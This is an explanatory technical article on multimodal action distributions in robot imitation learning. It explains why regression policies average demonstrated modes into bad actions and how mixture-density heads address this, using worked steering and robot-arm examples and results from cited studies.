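# Multimodal action distributions in imitation learning, and why regression policies average them

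## Behaviour cloning and demonstrations that disagree

Imitation learning methods train a robot or vehicle from recordings of someone doing the task, so nobody has to write rules for the task or a score for doing it well. In behaviour cloning, the simplest of these methods, engineers fit a neural network to the recordings by supervised learning, much as they would train one to label photographs. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, thought behaviour cloning looked like the shortest path to general-purpose robot policies.

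People seldom do a task the same way every time, though. If half the drivers in a dataset pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained to stay close to all of them can steer down the middle, into the obstacle. Roboticists have built several kinds of network output to prevent this, but they still disagree about how much the problem matters on real tasks.

### From a demonstration to a policy

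A demonstration is one recorded run of the task. Liu's *Imitation Learning* lists the usual ways to collect one: an operator guides the robot's arm by hand, steers it remotely with something like a joystick, or moves a paired device that the robot copies. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) uses paired devices. The operator moves two small arms, two larger arms follow, and the system records the scene and the operator's movements 50 times a second.

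Each record pairs an observation with an action. The observation is what the policy will receive at that moment, which for this robot means images from four cameras and 14 joint positions. The action is what the robot should do next, here a target position for each of the 14 joints. A run of 8 to 14 seconds gives 400 to 700 pairs. Zhao and colleagues used 50 runs to train a robot that slotted a battery into a remote control in 24 of 25 trials.

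A policy is a function from observations to actions. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, write the training problem for a network F with adjustable parameters θ as

minimise over θ: Σᵢ ℓ(F(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

where oᵢ and aᵢ are the i-th recorded observation and action, and ℓ measures how far the network's output lies from what the demonstrator did. If ℓ is the squared distance, this is ordinary regression.

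The network's encoder compresses the images and joint readings into an internal representation, and its action head turns that representation into an action. Tedrake calls the head an "action decoder" and finds it useful to classify policies by their decoder. A regression head outputs one action, and training minimises the distance between that action and the demonstrated one. A generative head represents a distribution over actions and samples one from it.

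Many recent policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, instead of a single action. At 50 actions a second, a chunk of 100 covers two seconds of movement. The robot need not carry out the whole chunk. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the number of actions predicted from the execution horizon, the number the robot carries out before it queries the policy again. For example, a policy might predict sixteen actions, and the robot might carry out eight before the policy takes a new observation and predicts sixteen more. A longer execution horizon makes motion steadier, but the robot cannot react to changes until the next query.

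### What counts as a mode

The training problem above assumes that the demonstrator's action is a function of the observation, so that each observation has one right action. Codevilla and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It is close enough to true for lane keeping, but in the data for many other tasks, the same observation appears with quite different actions.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, give this situation an exact form. Fix an observation s, and consider every action that demonstrators could take there (the "support" of the action distribution). The distribution has modes C₁(s), …, C_K(s) if these finitely many sets together contain all of those actions and

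Δ(s) = min dist(Cⱼ(s), Cₖ(s)) > 0, over all pairs j ≠ k,

where the distance between two sets is the smallest distance between a member of one and a member of the other. Each set stands for one valid way of acting. With K = 1 the distribution is unimodal; with K of 2 or more it is multimodal. Both K and Δ depend on s, so a dataset can be unimodal at almost every observation and multimodal at a handful of them.

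A simple example is a vehicle facing an obstacle. Its action is one number, the steering command a, which runs from −1.5 (hard left) to 1.5 (hard right). Half the demonstrations cluster around −1 and half around +1. Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1, and no action lies more than 0.3 from its cluster's centre. Any action between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the obstacle. The modes are then the intervals from −1.3 to −0.7 and from 0.7 to 1.3, and the gap Δ between them is 1.4.

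The definition needs the cut-off at 0.3 because a full bell curve has tails that never quite reach zero, so two bell curves would cover the entire steering range and leave no gap. In real data, a hundred drivers produce a hundred separate numbers with gaps between them, and a literal reading of the definition would make every number a mode. Anyone counting modes in a dataset must therefore choose how wide an empty stretch must be to count as a gap. A literal reading would also allow one set containing every driver, so K is informative only for the finest division of the underlying distribution.

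An in-between action, one that lies between the modes and belongs to neither, does not always cause a crash. In this example the in-between actions range from −0.7 to 0.7, but only those within 0.5 of zero cause a crash. No demonstrator gave a command of 0.6, yet it takes the vehicle clear of the obstacle. Knowing the modes, which describe the demonstrators' behaviour, is not enough to tell which actions cause a crash, because that depends on the road.

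"Multimodal" also commonly describes a system that takes in several kinds of input, such as images, text and joint readings. Tedrake uses the word both ways within a single chapter. The two meanings are independent, so a robot with only one camera can still have a multimodal action distribution.

Not every difference between demonstrations amounts to a second mode. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, one gripper hands a piece of tape to the other in mid-air. The handover happens in a different place each time, even though one person gave all the demonstrations, because nothing in the air marks the spot. But the places form one continuous region, and a handover halfway between two demonstrated ones should work about as well as either, provided both grippers go there. The demonstrations vary around a single way of acting, so averaging them does no harm.

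### Where the modes come from

Geometry is the most obvious source of disagreement between demonstrations. In Push-T, a test task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the robot sometimes has to get to the far side of the block, and Chi and colleagues point out that it can go round by the left or the right. The robot's own body can also allow more than one solution. Datres and colleagues cite the textbook case of an arm that can reach one point with two unconnected sets of joint angles, such as elbow up and elbow down. The average of the two sets may not reach the point.

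Demonstrators have different habits. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, collected 50 demonstrations of each task from each of six operators, two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. They compared these 300 demonstrations with 200 from one experienced operator. On a task of fitting a square nut over a rod, plain behaviour cloning succeeded 78.7% of the time with the single operator's data and 52.7% with the larger, mixed set. They attributed the drop "most likely" to the mixed data being both suboptimal and multimodal. These are different problems, since an operator who misses a grasp and tries again adds a mistake to the dataset rather than a second good strategy, and the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

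Some tasks have parts that people can do in any order. Chi and colleagues cite two simulated benchmarks, Block Push and Kitchen, in which demonstrators complete the sub-goals in different orders. At the start, the arm may head for one object or another. Once it has handled the first object, the cameras show which ones remain, and that part of the ambiguity disappears.

Pauses are a less obvious source of disagreement. If an operator stops for a moment in the middle of a task, every observation during the pause looks the same, but the recorded action is "hold" for a while and then "move". As Zhao and colleagues put it, the behaviour depends on the time step as well as the state, and a policy that predicts one action from one observation has no access to the time step. If it outputs "hold", the scene doesn't change, so it will probably output "hold" again. They report that robots running the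 older methods could pause indefinitely.

The remaining source is information that the demonstrator had and the policy lacks. Codevilla and colleagues observe that the camera image at an intersection does not determine whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight, because that depends on where the driver wants to go. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders (2022)* describes a driver who hears other cars' horns, while the dataset contains only images. In an example from *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning (2018)*, a person moves around an obstacle that the robot does not observe, and the robot learns to make the same detour even when there is no obstacle.

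These hidden-information cases call for more caution than the others. In Push-T, going left and going right both work, so a policy can pick either. But if a driver brakes because of a horn that the policy can't hear, and otherwise drives on, the data for one image may contain two clusters of actions, only one of which is right on any given occasion. A policy that reproduced both clusters in exactly the demonstrated proportions would still sometimes drive on when it should brake. Every mode is "valid" under the formal definition, but it is safe to treat them that way only when the choice between modes does not depend on something the policy cannot observe.

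### How observations and chunk length change the count

It follows that multimodality does not belong to a task as such. It depends on what the policy observes. Codevilla and colleagues write the demonstrator's action as a = E(o, h), where h stands for everything relevant that the observation o leaves out, such as the intended destination. The distribution of actions for a given o is then a mixture over the possible values of h:

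p(a | o) = Σₕ p(h | o) · p(a | o, h)

When two values of h lead to actions that are far apart, the action distribution has two modes. If the input reveals h, only one term of the sum remains and the extra modes vanish. Codevilla and colleagues did this by adding a command, such as "turn right at the next intersection", to the input. They argued that without a command, a car that had only learned to turn safely would wander the streets, choosing a direction at random at each junction. They also found that a network can ignore the command when it is just another input, so they built a second design in which the command selects one of several output branches.

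Past observations can also reveal h. *Behavior Transformers (2022)* predicts the action from the last several observations instead of only the latest. A single image of an arm above a table may not show which object the arm is heading for, but the preceding half-second usually will. Observations going back to the start of a pause also show how long it has lasted, which is enough to choose between "hold" and "move" if the operator always waits equally long.

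Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. Mandlekar and colleagues compared plain behaviour cloning with a version that has memory of earlier observations. On a two-armed task of moving a hammer between bins, with data from one operator, memory raised success from 17.3% to 71.3%. The gain is large, but it does not isolate the effect of multimodality, because memory can help in other ways, such as by giving the policy information about how fast things are moving. On their hardest task, where the policy received object positions directly, the version with memory did worse, succeeding 19.3% of the time against 29.3% for the plain version.

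Giving the policy more history can make the data unimodal without improving the trained policy, and can even make it worse. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied cases in which the history would eventually reveal what the demonstrator knew. Methods that train only on the demonstrator's own runs, as behaviour cloning does, performed worse on several control tasks with the history than without it. During training, the past actions in the input are the demonstrator's, but once the policy is running they are its own, mistakes included, and it treats them as though the demonstrator had chosen them. The paper calls the resulting naive repetition of past actions "latching".

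Chunk length also affects how multimodal the demonstrations are. Datres and colleagues extend their definition to chunks by replacing the single action with the whole sequence. In Euclidean distance, two chunks are at least as far apart as their first actions, so lengthening a chunk can create new gaps between demonstrations but can't close a gap between their first actions. For example, two drivers about to pass an obstacle on opposite sides may give almost the same command for the next fiftieth of a second and be a lane apart two seconds later. In a surgical grasping dataset built around two ways of grasping, Datres and colleagues estimated an average of about 1.5 modes with chunks of 10 actions and 2.3 with chunks of 30.

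Longer chunks can nevertheless help with pauses, for a different reason. A chunk predicted just before the pause can contain the whole wait and the movement after it. If the robot carries out the chunk without querying the policy again, the policy never has to choose an action from the ambiguous observations during the pause. In simulation, Zhao and colleagues saw average success rise from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100. Better handling of pauses cannot explain all of that gain, because chunking also leaves fewer decisions in which errors can build up.

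None of these remedies is available in the steering example. The vehicles approach the obstacle identically, the recorded history doesn't show which side a driver will choose, and the input includes no command. Both clusters belong to the same observation, and the action head must predict steering from that observation alone.

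## Why regression returns the average action

A regression head can output only one steering command for the vehicle facing the obstacle, although half of the demonstrated commands are near −1 and half are near +1. The command it learns to output depends on the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Under the most common loss, the head learns to output the average of the demonstrated commands.

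### Squared error leads to the mean

Hold the observation o fixed and call the head's output c. The average squared error over all the actions a that demonstrators take there splits into two parts:

E[(a − c)² | o] = Var(a | o) + (m − c)², where m = E[a | o]

If a is a demonstrated action, m is the mean of the demonstrated actions, and c is the policy's output, then a − c equals (a − m) + (m − c). Squaring this gives a cross term, 2(a − m)(m − c), which averages to zero because a − m does. The average squared error is therefore the variance of a plus (m − c)². The variance measures how much the demonstrators disagree, and it doesn't depend on c. The second term is zero when c equals m and positive otherwise, so the output that minimizes the average squared error is the mean of the demonstrated actions, whatever shape their distribution has. If the action has several components, such as 14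 joint positions, the squared error is a sum over components and the argument applies to each one.

If we ignore the small spread within each cluster in the steering example, every command is exactly −1 or +1. An output of 0 misses every demonstration by 1, so its average squared error is 1. An output of +1 matches half the demonstrations and misses the rest by 2, so its average squared error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2, and −1 has the same error. Training therefore moves the network away from −1 and +1, which both avoid the obstacle, and towards 0, which hits it. The optimisation is working correctly, because 0 minimises the training loss. Including the spread adds about 0.01 to each loss and doesn't change the ranking.

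The split doesn't have to be even. If a share p of the demonstrators steer right, the best output is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

Commands between −0.5 and 0.5 hit the obstacle, so the policy crashes for any p between 0.25 and 0.75. At p = 0.8 it outputs 0.6, which falls between the two groups' commands but happens to clear the obstacle. The output doesn't reach 0.7, the edge of the range that the right-hand group used, until p = 0.85.

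The training loss is only weak evidence of this problem. At the optimum it equals the variance of the demonstrated actions, 4p(1 − p), so it levels off well above zero. But a single broad cluster of actions with the same variance would produce the same loss, and the mean of that cluster might be a good action.

### The assumption of a single peak

Liu gives squared error a second reading, in terms of probability. Suppose the head's output μ is the centre of a Gaussian (a bell curve) with a fixed standard deviation σ. For an action with d components, the negative log-probability of a demonstrated action is then

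−log N(a; μ, σ²I) = |a − μ|² / (2σ²) + (d/2) log(2πσ²)

The last term is a constant, and dividing the first by 2σ² doesn't change where its minimum is. Maximising the probability of the demonstrations under this model is therefore the same as minimising squared error.

Regression assumes that demonstrations are noisy copies of one right action. When that is true, averaging them is sensible, just as a surveyor averages repeated measurements of one distance. But two groups of drivers who pass on opposite sides are not making errors around a common target.

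A bigger network does not stop a regression policy from averaging. Liu distinguishes the network's ability to compute complicated features of the observation from the output distribution's ability to represent several valid actions. Extra layers improve the features, but with the same output head the policy still predicts the mean action, only as a more complicated function of the observation.

Having the network output σ as well as μ doesn't fix the problem. The best-fitting Gaussian then has the same mean and variance as the demonstrations, so here it is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of about 1. Its peak is still at the obstacle, so a robot that carries out the peak action crashes every time. If the robot instead draws a command at random from the Gaussian, it crashes about 38% of the time, and the command falls in one of the two demonstrated ranges only about 29% of the time.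 The learned σ is a useful sign that demonstrators disagree, but it doesn't show where the good actions are. Mixture-density networks can show this, because they output several Gaussians.

Why does maximum likelihood put up with so much probability on actions that nobody took? Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, trace this to the direction in which training compares the two distributions. The usual measure of how far a distribution q lies from a distribution p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

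KL(p ‖ q) = E[log p(a) − log q(a)], with a drawn from p

Maximum likelihood minimises the KL divergence KL(p‖q), where p is the demonstrators' action distribution and q is the policy's. The divergence is averaged over demonstrated actions, so it heavily penalises a policy that gives low probability to something the demonstrators did. It does not explicitly penalise giving probability to actions they never took. When the demonstrations have two modes, a single Gaussian therefore minimises the divergence by covering both modes and the region between them.

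Swapping p and q gives the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own actions. It penalises the policy heavily for actions that demonstrators would hardly ever take, but only slightly for leaving out a whole mode. We can compare the two divergences using a Gaussian policy with σ fixed at 0.1, the same as each steering cluster, if we drop the cut-off at 0.3 to keep the logarithms finite. The forward divergence is about 49 with the policy centred on the obstacle and 99 with it centred on one cluster. The reverse divergence is about 43 at the obstacle and 0.7 at a cluster. Minimising the forward divergence would therefore steer this policy into the obstacle, while minimising the reverse divergence would steer it past.

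In the experiments of Ke and colleagues, policies trained with the reverse divergence settled on one demonstrated mode, while those trained with the forward divergence interpolated between modes. They argue that imitating any one mode is enough for many tasks. But training with the reverse divergence requires knowing how likely the demonstrators were to take the actions the policy chose, and a fixed set of recordings doesn't include those probabilities. Ke and colleagues either train a second network to compare demonstrations with fresh runs of the policy, or query an expert about the situations the policy gets into. Both options require running a half-trained policy, which plain behaviour cloning avoids.

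### Absolute error and the median

Engineers can also change only the loss, commonly to absolute error, |a − c|. If c rises slightly, the error grows for every demonstrated action below c and shrinks by the same amount for every action above it. The loss is therefore lowest when c is the median, with equal shares of the actions on either side.

The table gives the average loss for four possible outputs, again ignoring the spread within clusters. In the 60/40 columns, 60% of the demonstrators steer right.

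| Output | Squared error, 50/50 | Squared error, 60/40 | Absolute error, 50/50 | Absolute error, 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.96 |
| +1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.8 |

With a 60/40 split, a policy trained on squared error outputs 0.2 and crashes, while one trained on absolute error outputs the median, which is on the majority's side. Restoring the spread within each cluster moves the median to about 0.90, still well inside the right-hand cluster.

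With an even split, absolute error is the same for every output from −1 to +1, so the loss gives training no gradient to follow. The result then depends on accidents such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Including the spread makes this worse, because the loss rises slightly inside each cluster and stays flat only from −0.7 to 0.7. Every action strictly inside that range falls between the clusters, and most of them cause a crash. A narrow majority helps little. At 51/49, the loss falls only from 1 at the obstacle to 0.98 on the majority's side, a slope that ordinary training noise could easily hide.

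When an action has several components, minimizing the summed absolute error gives the median of each component separately. If there are two modes and one is more common, the result is the more common mode, but with three modes it can be an action nobody demonstrated. For example, say a chunk contains three steering commands, with 1 for right and −1 for left, and equal thirds of the demonstrators give (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). Two thirds of them steer right in each position, so the median output is (1, 1, 1), although every demonstrator steered left exactly once. A chunk of 100 actions for a robot with 14 joints has 1,400 components, so there are many ways for this to happen.

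### Two arm postures and a missed target

The same problem arises in inverse kinematics, the task of finding joint angles that put a robot's hand at a chosen point. Vijayakumar's *Learning with Distal Teachers* describes the general difficulty. The learner is given a target outcome, such as a hand position, and must produce a command, but no teacher supplies the correct command. A direct approach is to move the arm through many postures, record the joint angles and hand positions, and train a regression to predict the angles from the positions.

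*Forward Models* (Jordan and Rumelhart, 1992) describes why regression can fail when several postures put the hand at the same point. Regression averages the postures, treating the differences between them as noise.

An arm with two 30-centimetre links moves in a vertical plane, and its target is 30 centimetres in front of the shoulder and 30 centimetres above it. The arm can reach the target in two ways. It can hold its upper link horizontal and bend the elbow 90 degrees so that the forearm points up, or it can point its upper link straight up and bend the elbow 90 degrees the other way so that the forearm points forward. Averaging the joint angles of these two postures gives 45 degrees at the shoulder and zero at the elbow, which is a straight arm. Its hand is 60 centimetres from the shoulder, but the target is about 42 centimetres away, so the hand overshoots by nearly 18 centimetres.

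Averaging can fail because the set of postures that reach the target is non-convex. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, but some weighted averages of these postures miss the target.

Jordan and Rumelhart addressed this by first learning a forward model from joint angles to hand position, since each set of angles gives only one position. They then trained the inverse model through the forward one, so that the loss measured the hand's distance from the target instead of the angles' distance from recorded angles. Under that loss, both good postures score well and the straight arm scores badly. Behaviour cloning has no such measure, because its data contain what demonstrators did but no separate score for the outcome.

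Another option is to delete one posture from the data. That makes the data unimodal, but Datres and colleagues point out that it also removes alternatives the robot may need when an obstacle or a joint limit rules out the remaining posture.

### When averaging does no harm

Averaging is harmless if the average is itself a good action. If half the drivers on an empty road keep to 40 kilometres an hour and half to 50, a policy that drives at 45 is safe, even though no driver chose that speed. More generally, if the acceptable actions for an observation form a convex set that contains all the demonstrated actions, the set also contains their mean. Datres and colleagues call this kind of success "fortuitous", because it depends on the task's constraints and not on faithful imitation. That seems right unless the policy's engineers have checked the constraints and found the set convex, because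 then they know in advance that the mean is acceptable.

Convexity also depends on how engineers encode the action. In the arm example, the two postures have very different joint angles but the same hand position. A policy that outputs hand positions would have only one mode to learn. The lower-level controller that converts positions into angles would then choose the posture, and it might use a fixed rule that never averages the two.

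Averaging is also harmless when the observation predicts the mode well enough. If the share of drivers who steer right, p(o), depends on the observation o, the best output under squared error is 2p(o) − 1. If drivers who approach slightly left of centre nearly always pass on the left, then p is close to 0 there and the output is close to −1. The prediction doesn't have to be perfect, because in this example the policy can crash only if p is between 0.25 and 0.75. Frequent new observations can also help, because after a small drift to one side, the policy's position can indicate the mode even if the first observation didn't.

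Regression is therefore dangerous when an observation leaves the choice of mode open and the weighted average of the modes is an unacceptable action. A dataset can contain hundreds of different routes and no such observation, or just a single fork that meets both conditions.

### Why a network may switch instead of averaging

The derivation of the mean assumes that many actions accompany exactly the same observation. In real datasets, two camera images are almost never identical, so each recorded observation usually comes with just one action. A network with enough capacity can then reproduce every demonstrated action and bring its training loss close to zero, without averaging at any recorded observation.

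Such a network must change its output somewhere between an observation where the driver went left and a nearby one where the driver went right. If the output is a continuous function of the observation, it passes through the crash range on the way. The width of the band of observations where this happens depends on how quickly the output can change. Suppose the observation is the vehicle's sideways offset in metres, and the output can change by at most L for each metre of offset. The output then needs at least 1/L metres to cross from −0.5 to 0.5. The band is therefore at least 10 centimetres wide when L = 10, but could be as narrow as a millimetre when L = 1,000, in which case few vehicles would arrive inside it.

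The width of the band where the policy averages depends on details that have little to do with the task. Small networks, early stopping and noise added to the images all favour smooth functions, and therefore averaging. Extra demonstrations can also lead to averaging, because opposite actions then appear at more similar observations and the network's output must change more steeply to reproduce them all. A policy that switched between modes with 50 demonstrations might begin to average with 5,000.

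A result from Datres and colleagues fits this account. They trained a regression policy on BlockPush, where the arm can push two blocks to their targets in either order. The order varied across trials with different starting positions, and its entropy was 0.98 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. Because the policy always gives the same action for the same observation, it evidently followed one order from some starting positions and the other order from the rest. This doesn't prove that the network learned a sharp boundary between the orders from ambiguous data, because the starting positions may have been partly predictive of the order.

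When a policy switches sharply between left and right, a small change in the image near the boundary can turn a left command into a right one. Sensor noise alone could then make the vehicle waver on its approach.

### Tests with known modes

Datres and colleagues built four simulated navigation tasks in which regression can hardly avoid averaging the routes. Each task has a fixed layout and 1,000 demonstrations, divided evenly among the valid routes. The policy receives a single image at the start and must predict the whole 60-step route from it. Because the layout is fixed, all the demonstrated routes in a task are paired with essentially the same image.

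In Circle there are two ways round the obstacles. In Sequential there are two left-or-right choices in a row, which makes four routes. Corridor has 16 passages between a common start and a common end, and Radial has 16 goals spaced evenly around a common start. A run counts as a success if it hits nothing, ends within 0.1 of a valid endpoint in a square with sides of length 1, and is at least 0.8 times as long as the average demonstration. The researchers compared regression with seven generative policies that used the same image encoder and training procedure. These are the success rates, averaged over three training runs:

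| Task | Demonstrated routes | Regression | Range across generative policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 0.00 | 0.57–1.00 |
| Sequential | 4 | 0.00 | 0.67–0.96 |
| Corridor | 16 | 0.00 | 0.40–0.52 |
| Radial | 16 | 0.00 | 0.34–0.52 |

Plots of the regression policy's output show an averaged path between the valid ones in all four tasks. The loss was apparently absolute error rather than squared error. Absolute error doesn't prevent averaging when the demonstrations are split evenly between paths, so the zeros don't show how such a policy would do if a clear majority of demonstrations took one path.

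A regression policy can also score zero without colliding with anything. In Radial, the 16 evenly spaced directions average to almost no movement, so the regression policy should fail mostly by staying near the start. The tasks with 16 routes are also difficult for reasons other than averaging, since the generative policies failed about half the time or more.

In the surgical grasping task, which the same group ran on a physical robot, the average does fall somewhere harmful. The robot had to grasp a piece of model bowel on either side of a delicate region, and the 90 demonstrations were split evenly between the two sides. The regression policy grasped the delicate region in all 20 trials, even though it received a new observation after every two actions and so had many more chances to correct itself than the simulated policies had. Losing a mode was far less harmful than averaging in this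 task. One generative policy that had lost a mode always went to the same side, and it succeeded in 17 of 20 trials.

In *ElevateHead*, an October preprint, Yang (2026) varied the conditions one at a time. Yang trained policies to reach a goal beyond an obstacle in a simulated two-dimensional task, using 400 demonstrations that followed one, two or four routes. Yang compared absolute-error regression with five heads that sample an action, training each five times. The main measure is the gap, which is the average success rate of the five sampling heads minus that of regression.

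With one route the gap was −0.03, slightly in regression's favour. With two routes it rose to +0.72. Yang then arranged two routes whose average also led to the goal, and the gap fell to −0.04. The demonstrations still had two modes, so multiple modes alone did not make regression fail; their average also had to be a bad path.

Yang also tested hints by giving the starting position a small random offset that indicated the route. The gap shrank to +0.13 with an offset of 0.005 and to −0.06 with an offset of 0.02. These results are consistent with the argument about hints, and perhaps also with the one about steepness, since the smaller offset requires the network to separate nearly identical observations. Part of the improvement could instead come from the offset making each start distinguishable, which would help a network fit the demonstrations one by one even if the offset revealed nothing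 about the route.

The +0.72 figure has a wide 95% interval, from 0.32 to 0.93, which suggests that the result varied a lot between training runs. Absolute error would produce this variation if the two routes were equally common, because the loss would not determine a single output and the result would depend on chance. Yang did not test this explanation.

The pattern also did not hold on other tasks. Yang measured how multimodal several benchmark datasets were and used that to predict the gap, but the predictions were wrong for all six datasets from one benchmark suite and for two other simulated tasks. All of this evidence comes from simulation, and Yang had not yet run a planned test on a real robot arm.

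Yang's benchmark results show how much the choice of regression loss can matter. On a task called avoiding, in which a simulated arm moves between obstacles, regression succeeded 66.7% of the time with absolute error and never with squared error. One explanation would be that the median action, which minimizes absolute error, goes to one side, while the mean action, which minimizes squared error, goes down the middle. But on a pushing task, regression succeeded 10.2% of the time with absolute error and 68.3% with squared error, so changing the loss does not reliably solve the problem.

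## Mixture-density and latent-variable heads

Regression fails on the steering example because a single number cannot describe two groups of drivers. A mixture-density head outputs several candidate commands, each with a probability and a spread. A latent-variable head takes an extra random input, so the same observation can lead to different commands. Both can represent drivers who pass on either side, but they can still produce the average, either during training or when the policy has to choose a single command.

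### How a mixture-density network learns

Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, replaced the single Gaussian behind squared error with a weighted sum of m Gaussians, or components:

p(a | o) = Σᵢ αᵢ(o) · N(a; μᵢ(o), σᵢ(o)²I)

The network receives the observation o and outputs a weight αᵢ, a centre μᵢ and a width σᵢ for each component. The weights are positive and add up to one. A mixture of two components over one steering command needs six outputs. For a chunk of 100 actions on a robot with 14 joints, each centre is a list of 1,400 numbers, so five components need 7,010 outputs.

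Training minimises the negative log-probability of the demonstrated actions. For one demonstrated action a, the loss is

E = −log Σᵢ αᵢ N(a; μᵢ, σᵢ²I)

The gradient depends on each component's responsibility, which is the share of a's probability that comes from that component:

rᵢ = αᵢ N(a; μᵢ, σᵢ²I) / Σⱼ αⱼ N(a; μⱼ, σⱼ²I)

∂E/∂μᵢ = rᵢ (μᵢ − a) / σᵢ²

Gradient descent moves each centre towards the demonstrated action in proportion to the component's responsibility for that action. Bishop shows that at the minimum each centre is the average of the demonstrated actions, weighted by responsibility. So a mixture-density network still averages, but each component averages over its own share of the demonstrations. This averaging is harmless if the share all comes from one side of the obstacle.

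In the steering example, suppose training starts with two components of equal weight, centred at −0.1 and 0.1, with both widths fixed at 0.5 for now. For a demonstrated command of +1, the right-hand component has a responsibility of 0.69 and the left-hand one 0.31, because +1 is slightly closer to the right-hand centre. For a command of −1, these values swap. The weighted average for the right-hand component is 0.69 · 1 + 0.31 · (−1) = 0.38. If we move its centre there and the other centre to −0.38, the right-hand component's responsibility for +1 rises to 0.95 and its weighted average to 0.91. Another round moves its centre almost to 1. Gradient descent moves the centres to the same places in smaller steps.

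Once each component serves one side, the widths can shrink to 0.1, the spread within each group of drivers. The average loss is then about −0.19, compared with 1.42 for the best single Gaussian. (The loss can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.)

The mixture weights depend on the observation, so the same network can predict a unimodal distribution in some situations and a multimodal one in others. Bishop tested this on an artificial problem in which some inputs had one valid output and others had three. A single component held nearly all the weight where there was one valid output, and all three components had comparable weights in the middle of the input range, where there were three.

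### Where training goes wrong

Two components that start identical never separate. They have equal responsibility for every action, so they receive equal gradients and move together to the average, where they form one wide Gaussian. Random initial weights usually prevent an exact tie, but a near tie can also slow training. In the worked example the widths stayed at 0.5, but in real training the loss also increases them at the start, because every demonstrated command lies far from both centres. With widths of 0.5, the gradient that pulls the right-hand centre outwards is 0.56. If the widths grow to about 1 before the centres have moved, it drops to about 0.0003. Training can then stay near the averaged solution for a long time, although a much better one exists.

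The widths can also become too small. If a centre lands exactly on one recorded action, halving the width doubles the probability density there, and the loss for that example falls by log 2, or 0.69. The width can keep halving, so the loss has no lower limit. With a chunk of 1,400 numbers, each halving lowers the loss by about 970. Bishop had the network output the logarithm of the width, which keeps the width above zero but still lets it get arbitrarily close. The problem is worse with camera images, because each recorded image usually has only one action. A large network can put one narrow component on that action and give the other components almost no weight, so it never represents the other side.

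Engineers can set a minimum width for the mixture components or stop training early. *Regularisation of Mixture Density Networks* (Hjorth and Nabney, 1999) presents a Bayesian regularisation method and compares it with early stopping.

Some components may also go unused. A component's responsibility multiplies its gradient, so a component that explains no demonstrations better than the others hardly moves. Suppose a third component sits at 0 with a width of 0.1 while the others sit at −1 and 1. Its responsibility for a command of +1 is about 2 × 10⁻²², so its centre stays at the obstacle. Training lowers its weight instead, which soon makes it harmless if the other components cover every mode. If they don't, one of them has to cover two modes, and its centre can land between them.

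For the same reason, a mixture with fewer components than modes must average some of the modes together. Bishop notes that the right number of components is not known in advance. On his problem with three valid outputs, five components gave almost the same result as three, so guessing too high seems safer than guessing too low. But that problem had only one input and one output. On a robot dataset, extra components add many more parameters and more ways to fit individual demonstrations.

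### Turning the mixture into one action

A robot needs one command, and even a well-trained mixture can produce a bad one. Suppose 60% of drivers steer right, and the head has learned components at +1 and −1 with weights 0.6 and 0.4.

The mean of the whole mixture is 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · (−1) = 0.2, which hits the obstacle. Bishop points out that least-squares regression computes this same mean, so a policy that outputs it has the same averaging collapse. The mistake is easy to make in code because taking the mean is a sensible way to get one command from a single Gaussian.

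Taking the centre of the most probable component gives +1 every time, so the policy avoids the obstacle but never uses the left-hand route. Its output can also jump from one side to the other as the weights change with the observation, whereas a continuous regression function must pass through the commands in between. Bishop found such jumps on his artificial problem, at the inputs where two components' weights crossed. On either side of a jump, the output lay well within a valid branch.

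Sampling picks the right-hand component 60% of the time and the left-hand one 40%, matching the proportions in the demonstrations, then adds noise according to the chosen component's width. A sample can fall in a component's tail, but with widths of 0.1, only about three draws in ten million would land in the crash range. A safety checker can compute such probabilities from the mixture's formula.

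"Most probable" is ambiguous, because the component with the largest weight may not have the highest peak. Peak height is proportional to αᵢ/σᵢᶜ for an action with c numbers. In a chunk of 1,400 numbers, a component 1% narrower than another of equal weight has a peak about a million times higher, so choosing by peak height would select the narrowest component. Bishop recommends comparing the weights when a problem has several distinct solutions, partly because sparse data can make widths artificially small.

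He used this rule on a simulated two-link arm, 1 unit long in total, that can reach some hand positions with the elbow either up or down. The root-mean-square error in reaching the target position was 0.058 units for least-squares regression and 0.005 for a two-component mixture.

### Mixture heads in robot learning

In their 2021 robomimic study, Mandlekar and colleagues used a policy that combines a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier observations, with a head that outputs a Gaussian mixture. Its 71.3% success rate on the hammer task reflects the whole policy, so it cannot show how much the mixture contributed.

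Mees, Hermann and Burgard (2022), in *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, chose a mixture because a single Gaussian "will average out dissimilar motions". They divided each action's range into bins and used logistic distributions, which are bell-shaped like Gaussians but have heavier tails. A component with centre μ and scale σ gives bin a the probability

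F((a + 0.5 − μ)/σ) − F((a − 0.5 − μ)/σ)

where F(x) is the probability that a standard logistic variable falls below x. This form has a useful side effect. The probability of a bin cannot exceed 1, so a component can no longer drive the loss to minus infinity by shrinking onto one action.

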